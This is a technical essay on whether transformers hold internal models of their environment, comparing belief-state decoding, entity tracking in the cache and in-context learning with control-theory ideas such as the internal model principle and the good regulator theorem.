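Control engineers distinguish states from parameters by how fast they change. In their work on adaptive control, Åström and Wittenmark divide a process's states into two groups that change at different rates and treat the slow ones as parameters. The same approach suits the cases above, because classifying them by storage location works poorly.

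| What the system stores | Where | When it changes during use |
|---|---|---|
| Regularities learned in training | Weights | Never |
| Lessons moved in by distillation | Weights | Never |
| A trained cache for a document | Cache | Never |
| Recent readings and actions | Text and cache | Every token |
| A compressed record of a long text | Weights | Every 1,000 tokens |

The weights and the cache each appear in both roles. If they are grouped by how quickly they change, the trained cache belongs with the ordinary weights, and Tandon and colleagues' updated weights belong with the context. A control engineer would group them the same way.

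A better criterion than speed is whether the system's own update rule can change the quantity during the period under study. In a constant draught, the integrator's total stays at 3 for as long as the error is zero. It changes no faster than a frozen weight, but it is state because it would change to 5 if the draught did. Speed is a useful sign that a quantity is state, but to be sure, one has to disturb the system and see what changes.

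The answer can then depend on the period considered. If the operator of the heat-pump agent distilled each day's log into the weights overnight, the weights would be parameters within a single day. Over a year, they would be part of the state of a slower controller that includes the nightly training. That controller could follow a draught that changes with the seasons, but not the boiler, which goes through 24 cycles between training runs.

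## Does the residual stream hold a model of the environment?

Frozen weights can contain the rules for how an environment changes, but they can't track its current state. Researchers have repeatedly found information about the current state in the residual stream. They usually describe it as a *belief state*, the probability distribution over the environment's hidden states given the observations so far.

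Three claims about such a belief are easily confused, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that an experimenter can *decode* it from the activations. The second is that the model *uses* it to produce its output. The third is that the model *carries it forward*, so that the belief at one token is the input to the update at the next. Only a belief that is carried forward works like the integrator's running total.

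### One belief update in numbers

The usual test case is Mess3, a *hidden Markov process*, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Mess3 has three states, and each favours a different letter, A, B or C. In one version, the process keeps its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the letter favoured by the resulting state with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2.

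An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters starts by giving each state one third. After the letter A, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next letter is B, the observer first allows for a possible change of state, then multiplies by the chance that each state would emit B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After a possible change of state | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
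| Multiplied by the chance of B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Belief after A, B | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The products in the third row add up to 0.304, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still affects the probabilities, which is why state 1 is almost twice as likely as state 3.

In general, let $\eta$ be the belief, written as a row, and let $T^{(z)}$ be the table of probabilities of going from one state to another while emitting the letter $z$. Then

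$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new letter, so the observer can forget all the earlier letters. For an ideal observer, two contexts that produce the same belief are behaviourally equivalent.

### Decoding the belief

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. The model had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it never saw the hidden states. The researchers ran every possible input through it, up to its limit of ten letters, and calculated the correct belief for each. They then fitted a linear map from the residual vector $a$ to the belief $b$:

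$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle with one corner per state, and the decoded beliefs reproduced it closely. The fit improved gradually during training and held on the 80 per cent of cases that the researchers left out of the fitting. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

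Mess3 is a weak test in one respect. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that its next-letter probabilities determine the belief, and a good predictor has to compute those probabilities anyway. The second process that Shai and colleagues used avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. The first bit doesn't change the odds for the second, but it still matters for the third. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. However, the whole belief appeared only when the researchers combined the residual vectors of all the layers.

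Balcells and colleagues extended the finding to six openly available language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes and decoded the beliefs from the activations, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations fit the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities could.

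A good fit alone is weak evidence that training produced the belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026), a small single-author study, trained two-layer transformers on a four-state process and decoded beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.93 when the symbols were informative. Decoding from an untrained transformer worked about as well, as did decoding from the last four symbols alone. This is probably because the belief depends mostly on recent symbols, which even a random network passes on, so the decoder can do the Bayesian calculation itself. Thobani's rock example has the same problem, because whoever grouped the rock's states did the predicting.

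*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) measured the effect of learning the dynamics. It decoded a belief about eight hidden states from a model trained on text where those states followed one another in a regular pattern. The $R^2$ was only about 0.08 higher than for a control model that had seen the same states equally often.

### How attention manages without recursion

The exact update needs the previous belief. Attention can't supply it within a layer, because the layer computes all positions in parallel, using only the output of the layer below. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what one-layer transformers do instead. They trained models on several versions of Mess3, including the one in the example above.

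Attention in these models starts from $\pi$, the belief of an observer who has seen nothing, and adds a separate correction for each letter:

$$r = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big]$$

Here $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$ and $z_s$ is the letter at position $s$. Each correction is the change the observer would make after seeing only that one letter. In the example, this change shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each further step, and the trained attention weights shrank at nearly the same rate.

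For the letters A and B, the sum is (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), close to the exact belief of (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The sum overcounts repeated letters. After a long run of As, its value for state 1 levels off at 0.93, while the exact probability levels off at 0.82. The feed-forward part then adjusts the sums to nearly match the exact beliefs.

The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail on processes that change state often enough, because the influence of an old letter then alternates in sign and attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head did worse on such processes, and adding a second head solved the problem.

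In these models, the finished belief appears after the only attention step, so later positions cannot read it. At each position, the model works out the belief again from the letters and uses it only to predict the next letter. The model can therefore hold an accurate belief at every position without using one belief to compute the next.

A deeper transformer could do some real recursion, since each position can read the previous position's belief from the layer below, but a 32-layer model could chain at most 32 updates. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction that instead combines the updates in a binary tree, so the depth it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This construction shows what a transformer can do, but trained models may work differently.

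*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied transformers trained to predict a random walk on a grid. The walker's position and the elapsed time were clearest just after attention, and the feed-forward part then converted them into next-step probabilities. Recurrent networks, which do carry their state forward, predicted equally well without this separate stage.

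### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, the moves so far determine the position completely, so a correct belief about the state of the game is just the board position. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. They used a nonlinear decoder to read from the model's activations whether each tile was empty, black or white. The decoder's error rate was 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network, so the low error depended on training.

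Linear decoders still got at least a fifth of the tiles wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because the model encodes a disc's colour relative to the player whose turn it is. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found representations of the Othello board in seven language models.

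Li and colleagues also altered the residual vector until the decoder's output showed that one tile had changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, although the input moves had not changed. They made the edit at the newest position and repeated it at every higher layer, because those layers would otherwise take in information about the old board from earlier positions. The experiment showed that the represented board affects the next move, but it didn't test whether a later move would start from the edited board.

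*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also decoded the board from an Othello model with a single layer. A single-layer model can't use the board it computed after one move to compute the board after the next.

### Does the belief drive the output?

To show that a model uses a belief, an experimenter must change the belief and compare the new output with what Bayes's rule gives for it. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did this in a setting close to control. They trained a transformer on the joint record of two artificial agents that reacted to each other's outputs. The beliefs about the two agents occupied separate parts of the residual stream, and a linear decoder recovered both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing one agent's belief with one from a different sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the transformer's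 output and the correct prediction for the new combination of beliefs. Some other processes were hard to steer in this way.

For three agents of the kind studied, keeping the beliefs separate takes 24 dimensions, while one joint belief takes 728. This saving can disappear if the record leaves out one agent's actions. In one such case, the exact belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The heat-pump agent's full log contains both the controller's actions and the room's responses, but a log of errors alone leaves out the actions.

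Other interventions support the same conclusion. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), changing the represented hidden cause shifted the prediction of an unseen effect by the amount Bayes's rule prescribes. Balcells and colleagues replaced the beliefs at the last ten letters, and the large models' predictions then followed the new belief about as accurately as they normally follow the true one. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

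The effect of an edit depended on the layer, though. When Balcells and colleagues changed the belief in an early layer, later layers often restored the original prediction, despite the edit covering the last 5,000 letters. Presumably the model could still read the letters and recomputed the belief from them.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) warns that a model can hold a Bayesian belief and still reach its answer by another route. The paper's intervention changed the model's recommendations, but only with a large edit across 33 tokens and eight layers. An edit can also change the output directly, rather than through the model's state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that a common steering method gave the intended next state in 64 per cent of cases,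 although most of its edit lay outside the directions in which they had located the model's state.

### Is the belief the input to the next update?

To find out whether a model carries its belief forward or recomputes it from the text, an experimenter has to edit the belief at one token, leave the text unchanged and measure the belief after the next token. Suppose the experimenter changes the belief after the letter A from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and the next letter is B. The belief after B will be (0.171, 0.513, 0.316) if the model carries its belief forward, and (0.316, 0.513, 0.171), the same as without the edit, if it recomputes the belief from the text.

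None of the belief experiments above settles this. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. Balcells and colleagues changed parts of the belief that do not affect the next-letter probabilities and traced the change through later layers. They leave open whether the change affects predictions at later tokens.

The best positive evidence comes from Shih and colleagues, who used a different task. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to read a series of moves and write the resulting state after each one. Part of the state depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's internal vector at a written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in the other, compared with about 2 per cent for random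 edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly.

So a transformer can carry a state forward in this sense, at least when it has been trained to write the state out. In one version of the task, cutting a single attention link between the edited token and the next state removed 94 per cent of the edit's effect. The edited value had reached the next step through attention, as the architecture requires. This result does not show whether models do the same without a written record.

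### What this means for the internal model principle

If the decoding is exact, adding a token and decoding the new belief gives the same result as decoding the old belief and updating it by Bayes's rule. This is the commuting condition for a system with inputs. It holds whether the model updates its last belief or starts again from the text, because correct beliefs follow Bayes's rule in both cases. The principle doesn't require a separate stored variable, since the state can be the text or the cache, with the belief as a function of it.

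The same map would exist even if the transformer ignored the environment, because anyone who knows the process can calculate the belief from the text. The experiments show that the transformer does this calculation itself and, where interventions succeed, that its output depends on the result.

These beliefs don't meet the theorem's conditions either. New letters keep updating them, but Assumption 3 requires a controller that runs on its own once it has succeeded. They also fail Assumption 4, because Mess3 emits its letters at random and the same hidden state can occur with many different beliefs. In any case, the transformers in these experiments predict and don't regulate anything.

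The residual stream also holds only part of a model of the environment. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found both an accurate street map and a representation of the current intersection, which the model used to choose legal turns, in a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan. The map is the same on every trip, so it has to come from the weights, while the current intersection depends on the turns in the context. The paper recommends studying how a model represents, tracks and uses its environment, rather than looking for one self-contained world model at a single layer.

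Decoding the boiler's phase from the heat-pump agent's residual stream at every reading would show that the context determines the phase and that the model computes it. But if the software then removed the past actions from the log and recomputed the cache, the agent would lose the phase once the errors had gone, because the vector containing it lasted only one token step.

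## Is the environment's state stored in the cache or rebuilt when needed?

A belief held in the residual stream lasts for one token step, so whatever a model works out about its environment can reach later tokens only through the cache or the text. A model could use the cache in two ways. It might update a description of the environment as it reads, as the integrator updates its total. Or it might leave the record unchanged and gather what it needs when a question arrives, as if the integrator stored a list of past errors and added them up only when the total was needed. The cache is an exact state in both cases.

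A recurrent network can overwrite an outdated fact, but the attention mask prevents a transformer from doing so. To store the environment's current state in the cache, a transformer would have to put the updated description in the entries of newer tokens.

### Seven boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the two hypotheses with a task about seven boxes. The text first lists what is in each box, for example a peach in Box 1. Up to 12 operations follow, each of which puts a new object into a box or removes or moves an existing one. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the contents.

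The researchers trained linear decoders, or *probes*, on the residual vector at that final "the". *Global* probes predicted which box, if any, held each of 100 possible objects. *Local* probes predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question. If the model had built a representation of every box's contents and brought it to this position, both kinds of probe should succeed.

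In Meta's CodeLlama-13B, the global probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The local probes were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant facts in parallel when the question becomes clear, rather than building up a world state as they read.

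The global probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The prompt has already identified the box in question by the final "the", so even if the cache held the contents of all seven boxes, the model would need to copy only that box's contents to this position.

The researchers also trained probes earlier in the text, at the box number in each operation, to test whether the model encoded that box's contents at that point. Only 13 per cent of the objects these probes predicted were actually in the box for CodeLlama, and 15 per cent for the larger model, compared with 57 per cent for CodeLlama's local probes at the final token. But these probes read only the output of the last layer, which later tokens can't access, so they could have missed contents stored in a middle layer.

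CodeLlama was also bad at the task. With the same style of prompt, it named the exact contents of a non-empty box in 2 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on how many operations had affected the box. We can learn little about how a successful model keeps track of the contents from one that usually gets them wrong.

The models' mistakes are better evidence. After an instruction to remove an object, the models appear to attach a "remove" tag to the object's token, which makes them less likely to name the object later. Erasing the tag from that token brought the object back into the answer. A similar edit at the box number had no effect, so the tag doesn't specify which box the object left.

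This predicts particular errors. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, where it never was, the model may leave the hat out of Box 3. CodeLlama made this kind of error 84 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B 49 per cent. When the text removed an object and then put it into another box, CodeLlama still left it out 62 per cent of the time. A model that updated a list of each box's contents should not make either error. However, Llama-3.1-70B made the second error only 1 per cent of the time, so it must somehow account for the order of operations.

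### Addresses instead of answers

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies a single swap. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The model is told to swap the contents of R and S, then asked what R contains.

Earlier research found that models link a box to its object by giving both the same internal label, called a *binding ID*. After the swap, a model could reassign the labels so that R goes with the sock, or it could leave them unchanged and look up the label for S when asked about R.

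To test whether the model stores the state or rebuilds it, Oh and Demberg copied activations from a prompt with a different answer, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. If the model had already rearranged all the boxes by the full stop, the copy there should have changed the answers about every box. It affected the answer for only one box, while the copy at the colon had a stronger effect on all three. This is a fairer test than the global probes because the full stop comes before the question. However, the model could have recorded the new arrangement at other tokens in the swap sentence, which this test didn't examine.

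The result also shows that some information about the swap is present before the question, so the model doesn't leave all the work until then. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) suggests what this preparation might be for. A model can't predict which questions will follow a text, so instead of working out every answer in advance, it can store each fact with an *address*. When a question arrives, the model forms a matching *pointer*, which attention uses to fetch the fact.

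Researchers tested this on Llama-3-70B with stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In one pair of stories, the right answer was coffee in the first and tea in the second. The researchers copied the residual vector at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied it at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the first story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". This suggests that the vector held a pointer to a drink in the story at the earlier layers and the drink itself at the later ones.

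### What an operation leaves in the cache

These experiments examine what a model uses, but its cache may contain more. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, Wu and Shomali (2026) separated what the cache contains from what the model uses by splitting the model into a writer and a reader.

The *writer* is an ordinary model with frozen weights. It reads descriptions such as "Box F has the needle.", then an operation such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B.", and stores keys and values for every token. The *reader* is the same model with a small trained addition to its weights, which is active only at the question and the answer. In the main test, a mask stops the reader from attending to the descriptions but leaves the operation visible.

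The swap sentence names no items. If the reader can still output the contents of Box F, the information must come from the cached entries for that sentence, which the writer computed with the descriptions in context. Training can't have put the information there, because it never changes the writer.

On three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, untrained readers answered at most 6% of the questions correctly, while trained readers answered 75% to 100%. As a control, Wu and Shomali trained other readers on the same examples with the descriptions visible, and these answered at most 25% correctly in the masked test. The cache already contained the information, but the model that wrote it could hardly use it to answer.

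In a second task, written as lines of code, the trained reader could recover the values of `a` and `b` from the cache entries for the line `a = b`, but not the values of variables the line didn't mention. So the cache holds information about the variables each operation involves, but no complete description of the world at each step. This agrees with Tang and colleagues about the global state, but it also suggests that their probes at the operations may have missed local information that was there.

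To see how the untrained model uses these notes, the researchers made all the lines visible again and *transplanted* the cached entries for a swap from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt with different values. The model would give the donor's answer if it relied on a stored result, and the recipient's if it carried out the swap again on the visible values. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B carried out the swap again in 82.0% of answers and returned the donor's result in 1.3%.

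The trained readers gave the donor's result in 43.8% to 48.0% of answers, but that result also appeared elsewhere in the recipient's text. In a smaller check where it didn't, one reader gave the donor's result in only 11% to 20% of answers. So even after training, a reader rarely answers from the note alone when it can see the descriptions.

Another transplant tested whether the entries determine which earlier line the model reads. The recipient had the values `a = 14`, `b = 18`, `c = 20` and `d = 11`, followed by `a = b + 1`, so the correct answer was 19. The donor had the same values but ended with `a = c + 1`. After the transplant, the untrained model gave the donor's answer, 21, in 64.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% without the transplant. When the researchers also hid the line `c = 20`, the model never answered 21. The model therefore took the number from the visible line, and the operation's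 entries only determined which line it read. This is partly expected, because the transplanted entries include those for the letter `c` itself.

In another test with the trained readers, the donor's operation was the same as the recipient's, `a = b + 1`, but its `b` was 22. With all the descriptions hidden, the readers answered 23 in about half of cases. Transplanting only the entries for the letter `b` in the operation worked just as well, and in Llama-3.1-8B the information came mainly from layers 12 to 15 of 32. When asked for `b` instead of `a`, the readers tended to answer 22. So those entries held the number that the operation *read*, and the reader added one later. The integrator, by contrast, stores the result of each addition and starts its next step from that result.

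Wu and Shomali's experiment didn't compare trained readers of different sizes, so the reader may be computing the answer from the cache entries rather than looking it up. The reader also generalized poorly. After training on values from 10 to 25, its accuracy on values from 30 to 45 was between 0.03 and 0.17. A reader trained on three box operations answered "nothing" all 256 times when tested on a fourth. The two larger models ran with their weights rounded to four bits, and Wu and Shomali had no full-precision comparison for the transplant results.

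The tests' most important limit is that each used a single operation. A running state requires the second operation to start from the result of the first, and nobody has yet used this method to check whether the notes build on one another.

### When the model must give the state at every step

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that transformers can compute the current state at every token when training requires it. They trained models, mostly with 160 million parameters, to follow three or five objects through 100 shuffles and output the arrangement after each one.

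The models did this in a way that resembles the binary tree described earlier. In the simplest version, the first layer combines each reshuffling with the one before it, the second layer combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on. With $h_{t,l}$ for the result at token $t$ and layer $l$,

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

where writing two results side by side means applying the first and then the second. Each layer doubles the number of reshufflings covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. Some models first worked out whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, then used the tree for the rest.

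Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models simulated the process step by step, applying each reshuffling to the previous arrangement. The intermediate results describe what a stretch of reshufflings does to *any* starting order. Later tokens can reuse these partial summaries of the history, so these models neither kept a running state nor started again from the raw text.

Tang and colleagues found nothing similar in their larger models, where earlier arrangements of a box didn't appear in earlier layers. They suggest this is because their text names the objects in each operation, which makes them easy to look up. Training could also explain the difference, because the models that Li and colleagues trained had to output the state after every action, so delaying the computation until a question appeared would have had no benefit.

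The heat-pump agent falls between the two cases. It must choose a setting after every reading, but it is a general-purpose model without special training for the job. It also writes each setting into the text, so its last two actions already record the boiler's phase, whereas the models in the box task write nothing until the end.

### Why a transformer can put off the work

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds conditions to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem under which a regulator has to build an internal model. The original theorem doesn't show that a regulator needs one. In Wentworth's version, a regulator first receives data $X$ about a system $S$ and keeps only a summary $M$. It then receives further information $Y$, which determines the task, and has to act using only $M$ and $Y$.

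The theorem assumes that the regulator acts optimally and that $M$ contains as little information as possible while still allowing this. It also assumes that the tasks are varied enough. Whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about $S$, at least one possible task must call for different actions. Then, for any two sets of data $x$ and $x'$,

$$M(x) = M(x') \quad\text{if and only if}\quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

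so the summary is equivalent to the correct belief about the system, although it may encode that belief in any form.

The proof is short if each task has only one best response. When two sets of data justify the same belief, the best actions are the same in every task, so a summary that differs between them contains unnecessary information. If they justify different beliefs, the best actions differ in some task, and using the same summary for both would lead to a mistake there.

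Suppose someone reads a list of 100 instructions for the boxes holding the rabbit, the sock and the toy, then leaves a note for a colleague who will be asked about one of the boxes. Each instruction either makes one of three possible swaps between two boxes or changes nothing, so recording the whole list takes 200 bits. Recording the final arrangement takes only about 2.6 bits, because there are six possible arrangements, and any smaller note would sometimes lead to a wrong answer. If the question is always about Box R, about 1.6 bits are enough, because R can contain only one of three things.

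A transformer with full attention doesn't need to store the current arrangement, because its cache keeps entries for every instruction. Ordinary training doesn't reward a smaller cache either, so Wentworth's condition that storage be minimal isn't met. His theorem therefore doesn't imply that the model works out the arrangement before the question arrives. A model can still do so, as the models trained to output every arrangement show.

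The final token is a bottleneck because everything needed for the next word has to fit into one residual vector. But by then the model has read the question, so the theorem would require the vector to contain only what matters for that question, which roughly matches the local and global probe results. Training fits Wentworth's conditions more closely. After the training text is gone and before any user has asked anything, the weights have to retain what will be useful later, although training is neither perfectly optimal nor perfectly efficient in what it stores.

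Wentworth's theorem covers a single hand-over and does not address how a summary should change over time. Suppose the colleague has to read the next 100 instructions and leave a note for someone else. The second note can depend only on the first note and the new instructions. If each note is as small as possible, the sequence of notes tracks the arrangement of the boxes as it changes. This is much closer to the integrator, and a recurrent model with little memory is in this situation at every token.

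### Windows and summaries

A limited context window creates a similar bottleneck for anything older than the window. As in the heater log, the remaining entries can keep the important information from dropped ones, but a model learns to do this reliably only if training rewards it. A model trained with full attention and later run with a shorter window was not rewarded for doing so.

Training a model with short attention windows doesn't necessarily give it a dependable running state. Two of Tirmazi's video-game models had such windows in their lower layers, and both lost most of their ability to reproduce a room from an earlier visit when they had to read rooms they had generated themselves instead of the true ones. Their upper layers could still attend to the rest of the context, so this only partly tests the bottleneck.

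Long-running agents more often rely on *context compaction*. When the record no longer fits in the context window, the surrounding software replaces it with a selection or a summary. According to Tirmazi, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and similar tools usually have a language model write the summary.

Compaction resembles Wentworth's set-up, since the model must decide what to keep before it sees what comes next. Suppose the summary of the heat-pump agent's log records only that the room has stayed at exactly 20 °C all day. That is accurate but leaves out the boiler's phase, so the temperature would swing again until the agent had taken two new readings. A better summary would give the last two settings and, if the agent had to learn it, the length of the boiler's cycle. The agent needs only those numbers to continue, because only thermometer readings will follow. If the building's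 manager might also ask how much electricity the heat pump used yesterday, the summary has to include that too.

Real summaries are usually far from the smallest possible, and they may omit what the next step requires. Some systems avoid the bottleneck by keeping the old record outside the model. Tirmazi's software could send a room's original appearance to the model again, so the model could reproduce rooms from up to four times beyond its window without retraining. He also describes an experimental feature of OpenAI's Codex that keeps notes across context windows and leaves earlier windows searchable. An agent with that feature can again put off the work until it needs the answer, provided it knows what to search for.

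## What changes when the environment must be learned in context?

In an unfamiliar building, the heat-pump agent has to infer both the length and the phase of the boiler's cycle from its own readings. The context must then supply part of the rule for how the environment changes, as well as its current condition.

### Constants that become state

An unknown constant can be counted as part of the environment's state. For the boiler, the state and its update become

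$$\big(d(t-1),\,d(t),\,c\big)\;\mapsto\;\big(d(t),\;c\,d(t)-d(t-1),\;c\big)$$

so $c$ is a state variable that happens never to change. A short argument, which does not come from the literature, shows what this requires of a controller. Suppose it holds zero error against boilers of every frequency and, as the abstract theorem assumes, runs on its own once the error is gone. Boilers with different frequencies need different sequences of actions, while a controller running on its own produces only one sequence from each state. Its state must therefore differ from one frequency to another.

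The classical linear theorem doesn't cover this larger environment, because the update multiplies two state variables, $c$ and $d$. *Semi-global nonlinear output regulation with adaptive internal model* (Serrani, Isidori and Marconi, 2001) presents a controller for disturbances of this type, with unknown frequencies, and for plants that may be nonlinear. One part of the controller stabilises the loop while an internal model adapts until it can reproduce the control signal that holds the error at zero.

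A very simple version for the boiler would keep an estimate $\hat c$ and correct it after each misprediction:

$$\hat c \;\leftarrow\; \hat c + \gamma\, d(t)\,\big[\,d(t+1) + d(t-1) - \hat c\, d(t)\,\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between the actual disturbance and the predicted one, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and a 50-minute boiler, the gap between $\hat c$ and the true constant shrinks by about a tenth per reading on average. The gap takes three and a half hours to shrink by 90%, while the phase changes every ten minutes. So $\hat c$ is slowly changing state, although the rule that produces the next action uses it as a constant.

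*Time-Varying Internal Models and Regulation of Unknown Harmonic Signals* (2020) separates estimation from control. One component estimates the frequencies from the reference signal that the plant should follow, and the internal model uses the latest estimates. If they converge to the true frequencies, the controller achieves robust regulation. Convergence needs informative data. The recursive least-squares design in *Adaptive Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Unknown Harmonic Exosystems* recovers the external dynamics only if the internal model is large enough and there is *persistent excitation*, meaning the signals keep varying enough to reveal the constants. If the neighbour switches the boiler off for a day, $d$ is zero and the estimate above does not change.

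An internal model can also handle unknown frequencies without estimating them in the conventional way. *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation* (Isidori, Marconi and Praly, 2012) proposes a fixed nonlinear model that can offset an unknown number of oscillations. A good regulator therefore need not contain a separate variable equal to the frequency, so a search for one in a transformer could find nothing even if the transformer regulates well.

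### How attention can fit a rule

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, showed how a single attention layer can learn a linear rule from its context. The observations follow $s_{t+1} = \Phi s_t$, where the matrix $\Phi$ differs from one sequence to the next. The weights contain only a starting guess, $\Phi_0$. The construction assumes that each token already holds the current observation, the previous one and the starting prediction $\Phi_0 s_t$. It uses *linear* attention, which leaves out the step that converts scores into positive shares.

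For each earlier position $i$, the key is the observation $s_{i-1}$ and the value is how far the starting guess went wrong from there, $s_i - \Phi_0 s_{i-1}$, multiplied by a step size $\eta$. The query is the present observation $s_t$. Attention multiplies each value by the match between its key and the query, then adds the results to the starting prediction:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \Phi_0 s_t + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{t} \big(s_i - \Phi_0 s_{i-1}\big)\,\big(s_{i-1}^{\top} s_t\big)$$

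This is exactly the prediction one would get by updating $\Phi_0$ with one step of gradient descent on all the errors so far, then applying the updated matrix to $s_t$.

Suppose the observations are 8, 4 and 2, so the true constant is 0.5 and the next observation will be 1. With a starting guess of 0, the values are proportional to the two errors, 4 and 2. The keys are 8 and 4, and the query is 2. With a step size of 0.01, the prediction is

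$$0.01 \times (4 \times 8 \times 2 + 2 \times 4 \times 2) = 0.8$$

which implies a constant of 0.4. The layer never writes down that 0.4. It goes directly from the record to the prediction.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers to predict such sequences, and the layers learned this algorithm almost exactly. Ordinary seven-layer transformers, which received one observation per token, first learned to combine neighbouring observations. Their prediction errors then closely matched those of seven steps of a more elaborate version of the algorithm. When a single observation didn't reveal the system's whole state, the first layer gathered several earlier ones, as it would have to for the boiler. The evidence is stronger for the single layers, because their weights matched the theory. The evidence for the full transformers is mainly matching errors and successful decoding,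 which another algorithm might also produce.

The attention formula and the adaptive controller make the same kind of correction, an error multiplied by the observation that preceded it. But the adaptive controller corrects its latest estimate, while the attention layer starts again from $\Phi_0$ at every token and uses the whole record.

### From prediction to control

A controller also has to act on what it infers. Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer to swing up a pole on a moving cart and balance it. The masses of the cart and pole and the pole's length varied between systems. The model first received a record of up to 50 steps in which no force acted on the cart, then took control. During training, it imitated expert controllers designed with the true masses and length, but the model never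 received those values.

With 50 steps of context, the transformer stabilised 86 per cent of new systems from the training range, compared with 78 per cent for a standard controller designed for the average masses and length. Each figure comes from 100 systems, so the difference could be due to chance. The results are more convincing for lighter and shorter poles outside the training range. The standard controller stabilised none of them, while the transformer, given a long context, did better on them than on systems within the range. On heavier and longer poles, the transformer's success rate fell when the context grew to 50 steps.

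Training the model for longer made the results harder to interpret. An early version stabilised no systems with one step of context and improved as the context grew. A later version stabilised some systems even with one step, which is too little to determine three unknown constants. Smith and colleagues conclude that it had memorised a default behaviour. Some of its success therefore came from the weights rather than the context.

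Recurrent networks have this ability too. On the cart and pole, a recurrent network did better than the transformer with short contexts and worse with long ones, except on the heavier systems, where it stayed ahead. On the acrobot, a two-link arm with a motor only at the elbow, it equalled or beat the transformer within the training range at every context length above one step. Outside that range, with 50 steps of context, the transformer stabilised 22 per cent of systems and the recurrent network 14 per cent. Smith and colleagues did not compare either network with a controller that explicitly estimates the constants and then recalculates its actions, which would be the natural engineering benchmark.

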